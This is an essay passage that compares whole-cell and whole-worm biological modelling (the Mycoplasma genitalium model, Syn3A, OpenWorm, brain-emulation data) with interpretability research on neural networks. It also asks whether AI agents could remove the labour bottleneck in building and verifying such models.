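Modellers have come much closer to completeness with single bacteria. In 2012 Karr and colleagues published a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with only 525 genes. They split the cell into 28 processes, such as metabolism and the copying of DNA, and used whatever mathematics suited each one. According to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, the program solves each process separately for one second of the cell's life. The processes then affect one another through 16 shared groups of variables. *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* lists among these the number of copies of each protein and the positions of proteins on the DNA.

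*Multi-scale models of whole cells* reports that the model by Karr and colleagues required 1,900 parameters from more than 900 publications, and nearly 3,000 pages of code. Karr and colleagues used it to simulate 128 normal cells. *Construction of Multiscale Genome-Scale Metabolic Models* reports that the simulated cells' doubling time, chemical composition and gene expression agreed with laboratory data.

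The most complete model so far is of Syn3A, a bacterium from which scientists have removed nearly every gene it can live without. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulate its whole life cycle in three dimensions, from copying its DNA to dividing. The simulation includes random events, so no two simulated cells are the same. Their doubling time, numbers of ribosomes and lifetimes of RNA molecules match measurements. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, one 105-minute cycle takes six days to compute, and the average length of the simulated cycle is within two minutes of the real one.

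This is impressive, but experiments guided the model throughout, so some of the measurements it matches are not independent tests. The model also averages over the behaviour of individual molecules instead of following their atoms. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* reports that in 2019, biologists still didn't know what 91 of Syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes were for. A simulation can produce the right amounts of these genes' proteins, but it can't include functions that nobody has identified.

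### Virtual cells that nobody wrote

Many researchers now use the term "virtual cell" for a different kind of model, a neural network trained on measurements of huge numbers of cells. It takes a cell's gene activity and a proposed change, such as a gene knockout, and predicts the resulting gene activity. Researchers don't have to specify a mechanism, so the model is limited less by what biologists don't know than by what the data don't cover.

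Researchers do the same with nervous systems. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes models that learned to predict neural activity from recordings of 284 worms. Each doubling of the data divided the prediction error by about 1.57. To predict 180 time steps ahead instead of about 20, the models would need roughly 30 times as much data, or recordings of 8,400 worms. Another model, trained on two hours of recordings from one young zebrafish, predicts the activity of around 70,000 neurons across most of the fish's brain. No readable model covers nearly as many neurons.

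But a trained network comes without an explanation, so a biologist who replaces a cell with one has a second system to reverse-engineer. The earlier study of a network trained on single cells shows how easily reverse-engineering can go wrong, since the network's predictions did not depend on the attention heads that seemed to represent gene regulation. The network is still useful because it is much easier to record and ablate than a cell, and a good prediction can help a biologist choose which experiment to try. Ablating the network shows how it makes its predictions, though, and the cell may work differently.

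### Why size hurts

If each cell in a model can be in one of ten states, six cells have 10<sup>6</sup>, or a million, joint states, which a computer can check easily. Even with only two states per cell, the worm's 959 cells would have 2<sup>959</sup> joint states, or about 5 × 10<sup>288</sup>, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

Even a row of nine cells strained the memory of Fisher and colleagues' model checker, though a model may never reach most of its possible states. So nobody can check a whole worm by listing every combination of states its cells could be in.

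Composition helps if the worm divides into groups of cells that hardly affect one another. Its 959 cells could, for example, form 137 groups of seven. Each group has 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, joint states, so checking the groups separately covers 137 × 128 = 17,536 states. If each group also receives one outside signal, which may be on or off, the number doubles to 35,072, which is still tiny. The checker then has to confirm that the neighbouring groups send only that signal. If they also affect the group in a way the modeller has left out, the separate results cannot be combined into a result about the whole worm.

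Abstraction reduces the number of states inside each group. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reviews an extreme case, in which modellers represent a whole brain as 68 regions. Each region has three main variables: the average firing rates of its excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and a slow current that makes neurons less excitable after they have been active. Together, 204 numbers and the connections between regions describe the brain's activity. The simplification works best when neurons fire irregularly and are only weakly synchronised. It discards the timing of individual spikes, so it can't answer questions that depend on that timing.

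Engineers can combine abstraction and composition because their components, such as logic gates, are self-contained. Biologists still lacked such building blocks when *Biology as Reactivity* appeared, and the vulva shows why they are hard to find. A cell seems a natural candidate because it takes in signals and adopts a fate, but treating it as a finished block would have been premature. The 2007 model got a double mutant wrong until the researchers added a link between two pathways inside the cell.

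Fisher, Harel and Henzinger also wanted better ways to join models side by side, and to join a model of whole cells to models of the molecules inside them. This is especially hard when the models run by different rules, for example when the parts of one update in lockstep and the parts of another don't. Karr and colleagues avoided the problem by having 28 different kinds of model exchange results every second. That is enough to simulate a cell, but it doesn't let anyone prove something about one process and then use that result without considering the process's internal details.

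### The same test for networks

A language model has a similar problem with its inputs. If its vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 50,000<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>470</sup>, possible texts of 100 tokens. Testing can cover almost none of them, so any account of everything the model does has to be an abstraction made of parts that people can check separately.

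So far, researchers have managed this only for very small networks. Huang and colleagues' readable programs describe transformers of up to four layers that each do one task, and the programs only had to match the transformers' output on 90% of inputs. The proofs by Gross and colleagues hold for every possible input, but they cover networks that only pick the largest number in a short list. Work on larger models explains less of what they do. Gao and colleagues explained a few tasks in a model of Python code, and Hayes and colleagues predicted where many of the attention heads attend in a 3-billion-parameter model, without explaining what information the heads pass on. The largest current models have a trillion parameters or more and respond to almost any text.

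By this standard, modellers of bacteria are ahead. They have a rough account of nearly everything in a cell, whereas interpretability researchers have precise accounts of a few things in a network. An equivalent of the 28 processes would be a list of everything a language model does internally, with a crude model of each item and a way for these models to interact. Biologists could write their list because a century of biochemistry had already identified metabolism, DNA replication and the other processes, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model.

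Composition is difficult for networks as well, even when a circuit is small. Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit comes from a model trained to have few connections, but its main components still have 32 connections to the rest of the model that the circuit doesn't use. If these were inputs that could only be on or off, they would allow about 4 billion combinations, any of which might change what the circuit does.

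### Does AI remove the bottleneck?

One response is that researchers never had enough time to build such models. For the model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, they had to search 900 publications for numbers and write thousands of pages of code. AI agents can now do much of this work, so if a shortage of labour held back the whole-worm project, it could soon move quickly.

Engineers can prove that a program never crashes with a memory error, whatever input it receives. A model checker gives the same kind of guarantee for a few cells. Proofs about software have usually taken experts a great deal of time, so agents that could write them would make them practical for far more programs.

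Software has two advantages over a worm, however. First, people know what to prove. Engineers can state exactly that a program should never read memory that doesn't belong to it, even if they don't know what the program is for. Second, engineers can fix a bug that stands in the way of a proof, whereas researchers whose model disagrees with the worm can change only the model.

OpenWorm's roadmap lists five jobs for its next phase, including repairing the movement software and collecting the test data, with an estimated total of 133 hours. AI agents could probably do most of that work. The project has also started experimenting with language models to constrain and check its worm models, according to its news page. Money is clearly a constraint too. The largest gift in the project's history came in 2026 from John White, who first mapped the worm's neurons, and will pay for an update to an online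 atlas and for students' travel (Larson 2026, *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm*).

But programming can't supply recordings from the 121 classes of neuron that don't have them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) concludes that the main barrier to better models is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The full report describes a proposal by Haspel and colleagues to disturb every neuron in the worm and record how the others respond, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. AI might help run these experiments, but the worms would still need time to grow, and someone would still have to build the microscopes.

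For neural networks, the argument about labour is much stronger, because the data are already available. Within minutes, an agent can propose a program for part of a network, run the program and that part, ablate something and try again. Hayes and colleagues worked roughly this way when they had a language model write programs for attention heads.

Their good matches came mostly from trying every program on every head, rather than from the language model's analysis of each head. This can work well when tests are quick, but it relies more heavily on the tests to rule out wrong programs. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations that fitted one tiny network, so an agent that can produce unlimited candidates will also produce many wrong ones that pass. Someone still has to decide which parts of the network a program should describe, which differences between the program and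 the network matter, and which interventions would expose a wrong mechanism.

A successful program might also be too long to help. Karr and colleagues needed nearly 3,000 pages for a bacterium with 525 genes. If AI wrote a complete program for a large language model, people would probably need a second AI to explain it, and would then have to check whether the explanation was right.
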